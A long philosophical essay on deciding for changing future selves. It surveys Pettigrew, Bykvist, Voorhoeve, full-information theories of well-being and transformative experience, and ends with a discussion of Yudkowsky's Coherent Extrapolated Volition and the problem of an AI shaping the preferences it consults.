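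In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri (2022) argues that his approach gives people little practical guidance. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because his present self's values are closer to his own than his retired self's are.

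Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should keep the money for portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to argue that her retired self's values are morally better and so deserve more weight. Pettigrew's method allows this too, since it lets her set the weights. It can therefore support either choice, and is mainly useful for checking a decision reached another way. Burri still recommends the book, and doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

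Strohmaier and Messerli worry about bringing morality into the weights at all, because it seems odd if Anne can't rationally decide whether to have a child until she has worked out her moral obligations to her future self.

The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In an example about adopting a girl called Sophie, Pettigrew calculates a value of 2 for adopting and 1 for not adopting. When the outcomes also specify whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0, so not adopting becomes the better choice. This happens because the parent's feelings about each possibility would change as they got to know her. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or future self cares about, which is a lot to ask of anyone making a decision.

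### Comparing one self's wants with another's

Aneri's calculation makes sense only if her 3 and her future self's 10 are on the same scale. Decision theorists commonly measure how much someone wants something by the risks they would take to get it. On a scale where Aneri's worst possible outcome is 0 and her best is 100, a week in the mountains is worth 60 to her if she would be equally happy with a gamble that gave a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but this matters only when she compares her present preferences with another self's. If her future self's 10 were equivalent to only 4 on her present scale, conservation would be the better choice whatever the weights.

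Pettigrew rejects several ways of matching the scales. One is to score every self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. But then someone who imagined worse and worse outcomes would raise the score of everything else in their life without wanting any of it more.

Another approach, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each self and ask which you would rather be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can do this properly for experiences such as parenthood, because you can't know what they are like beforehand. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a study by Mathony and Messerli as some evidence against this. In that study, people mispredicted their happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for life-changing ones.

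A third idea is to look for things that both selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, which Aneri will presumably go on liking as much as ever. But a complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, and she would come to value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she does now.

Pettigrew instead suggests comparing differences. Suppose Aneri now values police work at 3 if she has good colleagues and −4 if she has bad ones, a difference of 7. After joining, she might judge that the value she places on police work with good colleagues has risen by about 7, which would make it worth about 10 on her old scale. One more comparison of this kind would determine the rest of the new scale.

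But Aneri needs this answer before she joins, and she can make the comparison only afterwards. Until then she has to predict the answer, perhaps by asking police officers how their own values changed. Even after joining, she would have to remember how strongly she used to want things. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that such memories are often inaccurate, like the kidney patients' memories of life before their transplant.

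Bykvist's view has the same problem when someone would favour both lives. Choosing between a life they would favour and one they would disfavour is easy, but choosing between two favoured lives means comparing how strongly two possible selves feel. Bykvist points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. This suggests that rough comparisons are possible, but they would not tell Aneri whether her future self's utility is 10 or 6.

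### Caring about which preferences one has

Perhaps people could decide which outcome is better by asking which preferences they would like to have. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something like this for big decisions. Someone who doesn't want a child but wishes they did would then have a reason to become a parent.

Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences can change too. A person might be glad not to want children while childless, and equally glad to want them once they are a parent. He also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should always take priority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could learn to love Handel, or could give up that wish as snobbery. In a 2021 review of the book, Strohmaier suggested that this proposal deserved more than the three pages Pettigrew gave it.

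Voorhoeve thinks people's wishes about their own preferences are too important to ignore (*Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*). Being committed to art means wanting to keep caring about it, as well as wanting to succeed as an artist. Voorhoeve therefore distinguishes *limited preferences*, which are preferences between situations with a person's tastes and values held fixed, from *extended preferences*, which are preferences between combinations of a situation and a set of preferences.

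Suppose Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, with a banker's values. His extended preferences might be:

| | Struggling artist with an artist's values | Successful banker with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Paul's rating as an artist | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Paul's rating as a banker | not given | 1 |

For each version of Paul, 0 is the worst combination and 1 the best. Pettigrew rejects this method of matching scales, but the disagreement between the two versions doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Paul the artist thinks that becoming a banker would make his life worse, but once he was a banker, he would be glad that he had changed.

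If an adviser judges each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. The adviser then has no reason to help him stay devoted to art unless that would leave him more satisfied in the end. If the adviser goes by Paul's present preferences, the banker's life counts as a bad one even when Paul thinks it is excellent. Turning him back into an artist would count as a benefit, even though he would no longer want it.

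Voorhoeve also considers an average weighted by how long Paul holds each set of preferences. If Paul had been an artist for 30 years and a banker for 10, evening classes in art appreciation could count as good for him even though he saw no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that no measure of preference satisfaction can fully respect both Paul's wish to shape his future values and the values he later holds.

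This argument doesn't apply to every change in what people want. Someone who cares only about pleasure might like fish now and steak next year, but their extended preferences would stay the same, because they would always want whichever meal they would enjoy more. The difficult cases are those where people change their minds about what is worth wanting. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul has thought calmly with full information each time, and that nobody has coerced or manipulated him.

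Voorhoeve proposes instead measuring welfare by a list of things that people with different values can all recognise as important. It would include health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in one's main projects, along with conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that a single list can't fully respect each person's own view of their good, but Voorhoeve answers that measures based on preferences can't either.

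The list might help a government compare how well off its citizens are, but it would not settle Paul's choice. Banking would bring him more wealth, while art might better preserve his current values, and someone would still have to decide which matters more.

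## Would full information and reflection remove the problem?

Voorhoeve assumes that the artist and the banker he might become would still disagree if both were fully informed. Perhaps a real person's possible selves would mostly agree if they all knew enough, and an adviser could then follow their shared preferences. Several influential theories define a person's good as what they would want if fully informed.

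### Asking a better-informed self

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these theories to John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for them. Richard Brandt gave a psychological version of the idea in 1979, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

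Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead defines a person's good by the advice an idealized version of that person would give. He calls the ordinary person A and the idealized version A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Something is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were going to be in A's position.

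Railton asks what A+ wants for A because A+ may want different things for himself. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who has tasted many good wines and wants an expensive bottle. That self could still see that the actual person, with a less trained palate, would not enjoy the wine enough to justify the price.

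*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to Sobel, Lewis requires only that people in those conditions be able to imagine accurately what they are valuing, not that they know every fact.

All these theories work well when someone has made a simple mistake. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, a fully informed version of the nurse would know about the rotas and budgets, and could tell her not to bother with the promotion.

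Information can also create wants. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Full-information theories can count pineapple as good for this person, which a theory based on present desires can't easily do.

None of these people has to change what they fundamentally care about. Lonnie wants to feel better both before and after he learns about the milk.

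### Wants that depend on lasting

Information is much less help to Bykvist's single person, who already knows that marrying would make them prefer to be single. Suppose this person is A, and A+ advises them before the wedding. The advice depends partly on A's standards for a marriage, which are relaxed at this point, so A+ may well favour marrying. After the wedding A has perfectionist standards, and A+ may then favour being single. Railton's definition allows this because it ties a person's good to facts about them at a particular time. In a footnote he sets aside the questions that arise when interests change.

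Bykvist argues that informed preferences will agree only if informing people removes even drastic differences in personality and belief. Knowing the facts and reasoning well about how to achieve one's goals would not do that, because what people want after learning the facts still depends on what they are like.

A defender of informed desires could reply that each possible self should also know how their attitudes would change. A bachelor who learns that he would not favour being married once he was married might see no point in marrying and stop wanting to. Bykvist accepts that this works when a want is *conditional on its own persistence*, meaning the person wants something only if they would still want it once they had it. He guesses that many people now think of marriage this way.

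But in the previous section's version of the case, the married person still favours being married, but favours being single more. The reply works there only if the single person wants to marry on condition that they would go on preferring marriage. If the married self's preference for being single has the same kind of condition, information may remove both preferences. The two selves would then no longer disagree, but no preference would be left for ranking one life above the other. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden has the opposite problem, because either want would last if it were met. Both wants therefore pass the test, and the choice is as hard as before.

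Other wants have no such condition. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not they would still favour it afterwards. Bykvist calls such wants *personal ideals*. Suppose a journalist is offered a well-paid job that would gradually make her comfortable with misleading people. Telling her she won't mind by then gives her no reason to take the job, and could easily make her more determined to refuse it.

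Reflection might lead people to give up some of their ideals, but nothing guarantees that all of a person's possible selves would end up with the same ones. A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knew all the facts about value and cared only about what was objectively worth wanting. Bykvist objects that the preferences would then be an "idle wheel", because what is good for someone would depend entirely on what is objectively valuable, and their ideal self would only confirm it. If married and single life were equally valuable, the ideal self would be indifferent between them and couldn't break the tie.

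### Why listen to someone so different?

An idealized self may differ so much from the actual person that its advice no longer seems relevant to them. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this problem in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. In one of Rosati's examples, a person freely points out their friends' faults. Their idealized self must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this makes them feel. But the actual person may lack empathy, and so may not care what an empathetic version of themselves wants. Norlin compares them to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves would order the chocolate pie.

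Shemmer describes an informed self (A+) who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. A+ then wants the actual person (A) to convert too, but A could reasonably refuse. Shemmer says Railton's theory does not specify how A+ should adjust his own wants to suit A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent to someone means promoting their well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

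In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who would love music if he knew more about it but now feels nothing for it. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that going to a nearby music festival would be good for David. Sobel could answer that people needn't feel alienated from a good just because they don't know they would like it. Parents appeal to this idea when they tell a child to try something because the child might like it.

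Which of them is right about David depends on whether he would enjoy the festival as he is now. If he would, his case is like the pineapple case, and the adviser has told him something useful about himself. If he would enjoy it only after years of musical education had changed his tastes, the adviser is recommending that he become someone else. Bykvist's single person and the artist who could become a banker face this second kind of change.

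In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends full information by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. An adviser would then have to consider the kind of person someone hopes to become as well as what they want now. This would help the journalist, because the adviser could recognise how much she values honesty. But if she took the job and lost that ideal, an adviser who started from her new motivations would leave it out.

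### Can one adviser know every life from the inside?

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser could exist. You can easily compare licorice ice cream with peach, since eating one leaves you able to appreciate the other. Norlin contrasts this with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity to them. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change personality so completely between them that, Rosati argues, no independent personality would be left to prefer one to the other.

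In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) reached a similar conclusion and called the approach "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of his argument on the forum LessWrong, describes the ways an adviser could learn about different lives. One is to learn about them without living them, but the adviser may then miss something that only living them would reveal.

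If the adviser instead lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, earlier lives would affect how the adviser experienced later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses cannot experience another as a first kiss.

To avoid this, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, so that every first kiss would really be a first. But the adviser would form a separate opinion in each life, and those opinions might conflict. Someone would still have to decide between them, which again requires a neutral point of view.

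The order of the lives could matter too. Three lives can be lived in six orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Railton hoped to predict what A+ would want by breaking a huge change in belief into small ones, since people can often tell how a single new fact would affect a desire. He admitted that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'". He also suggested that desires tend to become more alike as beliefs do, so everything A+ believes, taken together, might largely determine what A+ wants.

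The colostomy research gives some reason to doubt that full information would remove the problem. Former and current patients disagreed about the condition, even though most people in both groups had lived both with and without a colostomy. But the two groups consisted of different people, so the comparison falls well short of showing what perfectly informed people would think.

#### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

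Norlin points out that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to theories that require complete knowledge of every option. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if they knew as much as they were capable of knowing. Such a theory would still correct Lonnie's and the nurse's preferences, but it would not help the single person.

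Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on assuming that the adviser must never make a mistake. An adviser who may sometimes be wrong can work with incomplete information and tolerate some conflicting opinions. Gwern's summary also covers two theses that defend the approach. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time, and accepts that the ranking may be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it.

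These replies weaken the claim that nobody could compare two lives. People choose between careers without experiencing either in full, and some choose well. But small errors matter little only when one life is clearly better. If the adviser's ranking depends on whether they were most recently a philosopher or a fiddler, allowing for error doesn't settle which ranking is wrong.

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, describes another way to avoid the problem, which he associates with Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin. They measure how well each life satisfies the desires the person has in it, and how strong those desires are, so nobody has to appreciate several lives at once. This is close to Bykvist's way of comparing lives, and it has the same difficulty with comparing how strongly two possible selves feel.

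### Becoming a parent

L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* describes ordinary people who face a similar problem. By her definitions, which Friedman (2015) quotes in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, an experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could learn only from that kind of experience. It is *personally transformative* if it changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences, or changes how they experience being themselves.

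Paul argues that having a first child usually teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also changes what they want. People often try to decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like and asking whether they want that. If only parents can know what it is like, people without children can't assign a value to becoming a parent. Even if they could, becoming a parent might change the preferences they based that value on.

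People without children can ask parents what to expect, which helps with many practical questions, such as how much sleep they will lose. Sobel makes a similar point about restaurants. We ask local people where to eat because they know more than we do and may have similar tastes, and it would be strange to refuse their advice as alien. But becoming parents has already changed the people giving advice about parenthood. They can report that they are glad to have children, and a person who doesn't yet have a parent's values may wonder how much weight to give that.

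Another reply is to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty and estimate how likely each possible future self is, as Pettigrew's method allows. If the person can make reasonable estimates, this deals with not knowing what parenthood is like, but they still have to set the weights.

An ideal adviser doesn't avoid Paul's argument just by being well informed. If parenthood teaches people something they can't learn any other way, the adviser must have been a parent to know it, and may have a parent's preferences as a result.

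But people may be able to know what it is like to want something after they have stopped wanting it. Former smokers can remember a craving vividly and be glad that it has gone. An adviser with a good enough memory might likewise understand a parent's attachment without sharing it. Beaulieu similarly argues that memory can give access to different points of view. Such detached understanding is more plausible for cravings than for love of a particular child, since a parent who remembered the love but no longer felt it would have changed a great deal.

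### Why should informed wants count?

These difficulties make it reasonable to ask why people's preferences need idealizing at all. *Subjectivists* about well-being think things are good for someone because that person wants them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones.

Enoch compares wants to a watch. We check a watch's batteries because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If showing three o'clock made it three o'clock, the watch would be right whatever state its batteries were in. Similarly, improving someone's wants makes sense if wants are a way of finding out what is good for them. But if wants make things good, Enoch sees no independent fact that improving them would help us find. He thinks subjectivists idealize to patch up a theory that would otherwise give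 the wrong answers about people like Lonnie.

Sobel replies that the informed person does have something to get right: what the options would be like, which is an ordinary fact that doesn't depend on anyone's wants. If the nurse wants the job she imagines, full of training junior staff, then in a sense she doesn't want the actual job. Informing her lets her respond to the actual job, and we don't have to assume first whether it would be good for her.

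Sobel compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavour ought to win.

This seems a good answer to Enoch in cases of simple misprediction. Enoch allows that subjectivists are in a better position if they admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value rather than describing it. But Sobel says that an idealization loses his justification for it to the extent that it cannot give an accurate picture of the options, and his 1994 paper argued that no one can have such a picture of all their possible lives. A tester can also remove the taste of one ice cream before offering the next, but can't remove the effects of twenty years of marriage in the same way.

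Even an accurate forecast would not be enough for Bykvist's single person, because the single self and the married self could share that forecast and still rank the two lives differently.

### Different ways of reflecting

Reflection might settle conflicts among a person's wants that information can't, but people can reflect in many ways and reach different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the single person believes that marriage is sacred but also hates the thought of being tied down. They may dismiss the dislike as something to overcome if they give priority to general principles, or give up the principle if they give priority to strong and stable feelings.

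In a passage Sobel quotes, Arthur Ripstein argues that nobody can choose between possible idealizations without looking at their results, and that judging those results requires an independent standard. Sobel thinks the aim of an accurate forecast can guide the choice. That aim does rule out silly procedures. For example, a procedure that counted only what people want on Tuesdays would favour no particular goods, but there would be no reason to think it showed what they care about. Aiming for accuracy does not determine how someone should weigh a principle against a feeling when both concern the same well-understood option.

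An adviser might follow the person's own views about how to reflect. This respects their outlook, but they may be torn about how to reflect as well as about whether to marry. Their views may also be wrong. For example, someone might want to discuss the question only with people who already agree with them. An adviser who overruled this would need a reason beyond the person's own views for preferring a different procedure.

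Asking which procedure people would choose after careful reflection doesn't help much, because the answer may depend on how they reflected. A person who spent a year thinking in a monastery might recommend monasteries, while the same person after a year among married friends might recommend talking to friends. Either way, the person would approve of the procedure they had followed. Reflecting for ten years instead of one might not remove the difference, and any time limit would need its own justification.

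Different procedures might still lead to the same conclusions if people carried them far enough. Nobody has shown whether they would. Even if they didn't, an adviser could rely on the conclusions that nearly all reasonable procedures shared. Hardly any would have Lonnie drink the milk. Their conclusions about the marriage are more likely to differ, because each procedure gives a different weight to ideals that marrying would change.

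## Can extrapolated volition be defined if acting on it changes it?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known proposal for an AI that serves idealized preferences, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. Such an AI would have the same trouble with Bykvist's single person as a human adviser would. Yudkowsky noticed this problem and gave the example of a person who stops wanting something when they get it and wants it again when they don't. He also admitted that he had not worked out how an AI could consult people's future wishes while shaping that future.

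### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not be helping him.

There are several ways to explain why. Fred would be happier opening box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. Finally, he will predictably wish he had chosen B if he gets A, but will be satisfied if he gets B.

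All these explanations lead to the same box for Fred. The last one doesn't settle the case of Bykvist's single person, who would wish for the other life whichever one they chose.

To work out someone's volition, an AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. The procedure uses what the AI knows about the person's mind and the world to estimate what the person would want. This is easy in the box example, but much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is how he would want one programmed. He would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible Freds would write different programs. But some of Fred's current wishes already apply, such as not wanting an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

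### What humanity would want if...

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea from Fred to everyone. Yudkowsky defines it as what we would wish for under four conditions:

- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew that the diamond was there.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thinking.
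- *If we "were more the people we wished we were".* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- *If we "had grown up farther together".* People develop by living with other people, so the AI should not imagine how each of them would turn out "alone in a padded cell".

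The AI would act on wishes that many people shared after this extrapolation. It would also use people's extrapolated wishes to decide which of their desires to count and whether to replace the procedure with another.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three measures to describe how trustworthy an extrapolation is. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the AI can't find out more, your volition about the banana is spread out.

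*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people should act on a friend's extrapolated volition only when the distance is short. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that.

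*Muddle* is self-contradiction, including cases Yudkowsky describes as "damned if you do and damned if you don't". In his example, you will lose interest in a banana if someone gives you one tomorrow, and complain about going without if nobody does.

The banana example has the same structure as the single person's dilemma, with less at stake. An AI could predict perfectly what you would want with or without the banana, but it couldn't decide from that prediction whether to give you one. This problem can arise even when there is no spread and you aren't wrong about what bananas are like.

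Yudkowsky also uses "muddle" for a case in which Fred refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is then bewildered to find box A empty. A fact would clear up this muddle if Fred were willing to listen, but no fact would clear up the muddle about bananas.

### Rules for an unsettled volition

Yudkowsky gives the AI several rules for cases where people's volitions are unclear or in conflict. One is that muddled wishes count for less. If 60% of humanity had a weak, muddled preference, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% might counter it.

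The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular result. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. In a later comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of everyone's volition that turn out to be coherent, not that all of it will be.

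When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", though he would let the AI try one other order of evaluation before giving up.

These rules suit the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden, because an adviser can keep both lives available and let the philosopher pick. They work less well in the banana case, because an AI that holds back leaves you without a banana, and you will complain. Likewise, while the AI waits, the single person is still single and wants to marry. Listening for "no" doesn't settle the matter either, because the person objects to staying single but would also object to being married once married. The AI can break the tie by treating the present situation as the default, but then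 the result depends on what that situation happened to be.

The rules at least leave the decision with the person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, give this person the pizza they would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure that nothing on it is poisonous. It could also explain that these preferences are circular and ask what the person wants done, unless the answer depended too much on the explanation. Similarly, an AI can help the single person with everything they would want either way, such as good health, and leave the decision about marriage to them.

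### An AI that shapes the future it consults

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict whether present choices would damage things people would later value. He wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But he also saw that the AI would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still thinking about how to keep the resulting "order-of-evaluation problem" from becoming an infinite recursion.

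To decide whether to help someone marry, the AI has to know what they will want afterwards, but that depends on whether it helps them. It is therefore unclear which question the AI should answer first.

Defining wisdom raises a similar problem, because asking how you would define it if you were wiser already requires a definition. Yudkowsky suggests first asking how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then putting the same question to the slightly wiser self who results, and repeating this until the answer stops changing. This works if the answers eventually settle.

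Arbital says an AI should consider how people's views would change if they learned new facts, heard more arguments or understood themselves better, rather than predict what civilizations will actually think in a thousand years. The AI's own actions would affect that future, and if it did nothing, people might have ruined their own minds by then while trying to modify them. What the AI does in the real world need not change the imagined people whose views it considers. Arbital's short definition of CEV also leaves out growing up together, the condition that most obviously requires a world to grow up in.

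LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, which sets out the moral theory behind CEV, goes further and defines what is right for a person at a given moment by extrapolating the mind they have at that moment. On this theory, taking a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right.

The strongest answer to the worry that acting on a volition changes it is for the AI to extrapolate people once, before acting, so that nothing it does afterwards alters the standard. But this is a version of going by present preferences and has the same weakness. The pill is an easy case because hardly anyone today would want to become a killer. Marriage is harder because the married self is neither drugged nor wicked. If the AI extrapolates only the unmarried self, the married self's preferences matter only as much as the unmarried self cares about them.

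Many people care whether they will approve of their choices later. If the single person wants whichever life they would still prefer once they were living it, their present volition already depends on what they would want after the change. Even if the AI extrapolates that volition only once, it may find no life that meets this condition.

A designer could try to avoid the circularity by removing part of what the extrapolated person knows. Arbital describes doing this for a different purpose, in a version of CEV where the people who built the AI can veto the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the veto, the AI deletes the worry so that the veto doesn't influence the wishes it is supposed to check. In the banana example, the AI would have to ask what you want without letting you know whether you had a banana. You might give a definite answer, but you would abandon it once you found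 out.

### Outcomes that people would still rank best

A mathematical illustration, which is not from Yudkowsky's essay, makes the problem exact. An outcome is a *fixed point* if the person would still rank it best after it happened. An AI could then look for a fixed point and aim for it. For Fred and the diamond, this means looking for a choice he won't regret.

| Options | What the person ranks best if they get the first option | What they rank best if they get the second | Fixed points |
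|---|---|---|---|
| Box A or box B | Box B | Box B | Box B |
| A banana or no banana | No banana | A banana | None |
| Staying single or marrying | Marrying | Staying single | None |
| Oxford or fiddling | Oxford | Fiddling | Both |

Suppose the AI first assumes that the person will stay single. It predicts that they would then want to marry. If it then assumes that they marry, it predicts that they would want to be single, and so on for ever. This is the infinite recursion that worried Yudkowsky. For the philosopher, the AI's search ends immediately, at whichever option it assumed first. If it first assumes Oxford, it finds that Oxford is best, and if it first assumes fiddling, it finds that fiddling is best.

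Even a single fixed point may not be the best outcome, because it shows only that a preference would last, not that the person would be better off. The person thinking of emigrating would rank staying first whether they stayed or left, so staying is the only fixed point. But Bykvist's way of comparing lives favours emigrating.

#### Tossing a coin

Randomizing can create stability in games. Any fixed move in rock paper scissors can be beaten, but if both players choose each move at random with probability one third, neither can do better by changing strategy. An AI might therefore consider choosing at random whether the single person marries.

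Flipping a coin doesn't help if the person's wants respond to what actually happens. Whatever the odds, they will want to be single if the result is that they marry, and want to marry if the result is that they stay single.

It could help if their wants responded to the odds instead. In Bykvist's numbers, the single self prefers marriage by 2 points, and the married self prefers being single by 2 points. Suppose that before the toss, someone with a probability *p* of marrying has a blend of these preferences:

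preference for marriage = 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 2 − 4*p*

When *p* is one half, this is zero, so the person is content with an even chance until they see how the coin landed.

#### Half a banana

Dividing a good can work better than tossing a coin to decide whether someone gets it. Suppose someone who has *x* bananas would want to have 1 − *x*. They would be dissatisfied with either no banana or a whole one, but with half a banana they would have exactly what they want.

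An AI that kept following the person's wants would miss this fixed point, because it would alternate between zero bananas and one. To find it, the AI would have to solve *x* = 1 − *x* directly. So a fixed point can exist even if the search never settles. A fractional solution like this is harder to apply to marriages and careers, which can't easily be divided.

#### Rising aspirations

The same method applies to someone who wants more each time they get more. Let *x* be the amount they have, and suppose that:

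amount wanted = *a* + *d* × *x*

Here *a* is what they would want if they had nothing, and *d* is how much their aspiration rises with each extra unit they have. If *a* is 10 and *d* is 0.6, and the AI keeps giving them what they want, the amounts are:

| Has | 0 | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 25 |

Each step is 60% as large as the one before, so the amounts get closer and closer to 25. The fixed point is where the person has exactly what they want:

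*x* = *a* ÷ (1 − *d*) = 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25

If *d* is 1, the person always wants 10 more than they have. If *d* is 1.2, they want 10 more, then 12 more, then 14.4 more, so giving them what they want leaves them further from having enough.

Small errors in *d* also matter, because the fixed point is 20 if *d* is 0.5, about 33 if it is 0.7, and 100 if it is 0.9. Van Praag's estimates of preference drift were below 1, which is mildly encouraging, but they concern percentage changes in the income people call good, not the amount they want.

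In this example, the AI can satisfy the person by giving them 25, but that doesn't mean it should. Supplying 25 may place a heavy burden on other people, and the person would have called 10 enough at the start.

### What if CEV only chooses the first procedure?

Yudkowsky presents CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out what system people want, so he could reply that it was never meant to decide whether anyone should marry. People might choose a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, or might not want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all. He guesses that they would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of their future to them.

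This makes the problem much smaller. Nearly everyone wants an AI not to kill them, and hardly anyone it spared would later wish it had killed them. A similar view on Arbital is that an AI should protect people from being turned into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. An AI can do a lot of good by acting on wants that people would still have afterward, without having to settle the rest.

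But choosing a procedure can also change what people want. People who grew up under a particular system might approve of it only because it shaped them. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition could lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up in what he calls a "Nice Place to Live". This is reasonable if people today would also consider all the endpoints good, but less reassuring if one of them seems good only to the people the system has produced.

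Asking people how they want to resolve such conflicts leads to the same difficulty. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are values too, and people disagree about them.

Treating CEV as a first procedure also weakens some of its safeguards. Partway through the essay, Yudkowsky decides that the rules about agreement and influence belong in a Nice Place to Live, and perhaps not in the initial dynamic. If the AI needed wide agreement before making any large change, people might never correct the programmers' first attempt. He allows that the rules could stay if they didn't cause this problem. But without them, a muddled wish could have more influence while people are choosing the system than once they are living in it.

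A human check might make up for this. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The judge would catch a disaster, but would also judge the future by present standards. Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain something that would horrify us, much as America in 2000 would have horrified some Americans in 1800. A judge who stopped any horrifying future might therefore stop one that its inhabitants would rightly value.

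Arbital does not recommend CEV for anyone's first very capable AI, because CEV is too hard to get right, and suggests starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

### Recent criticisms

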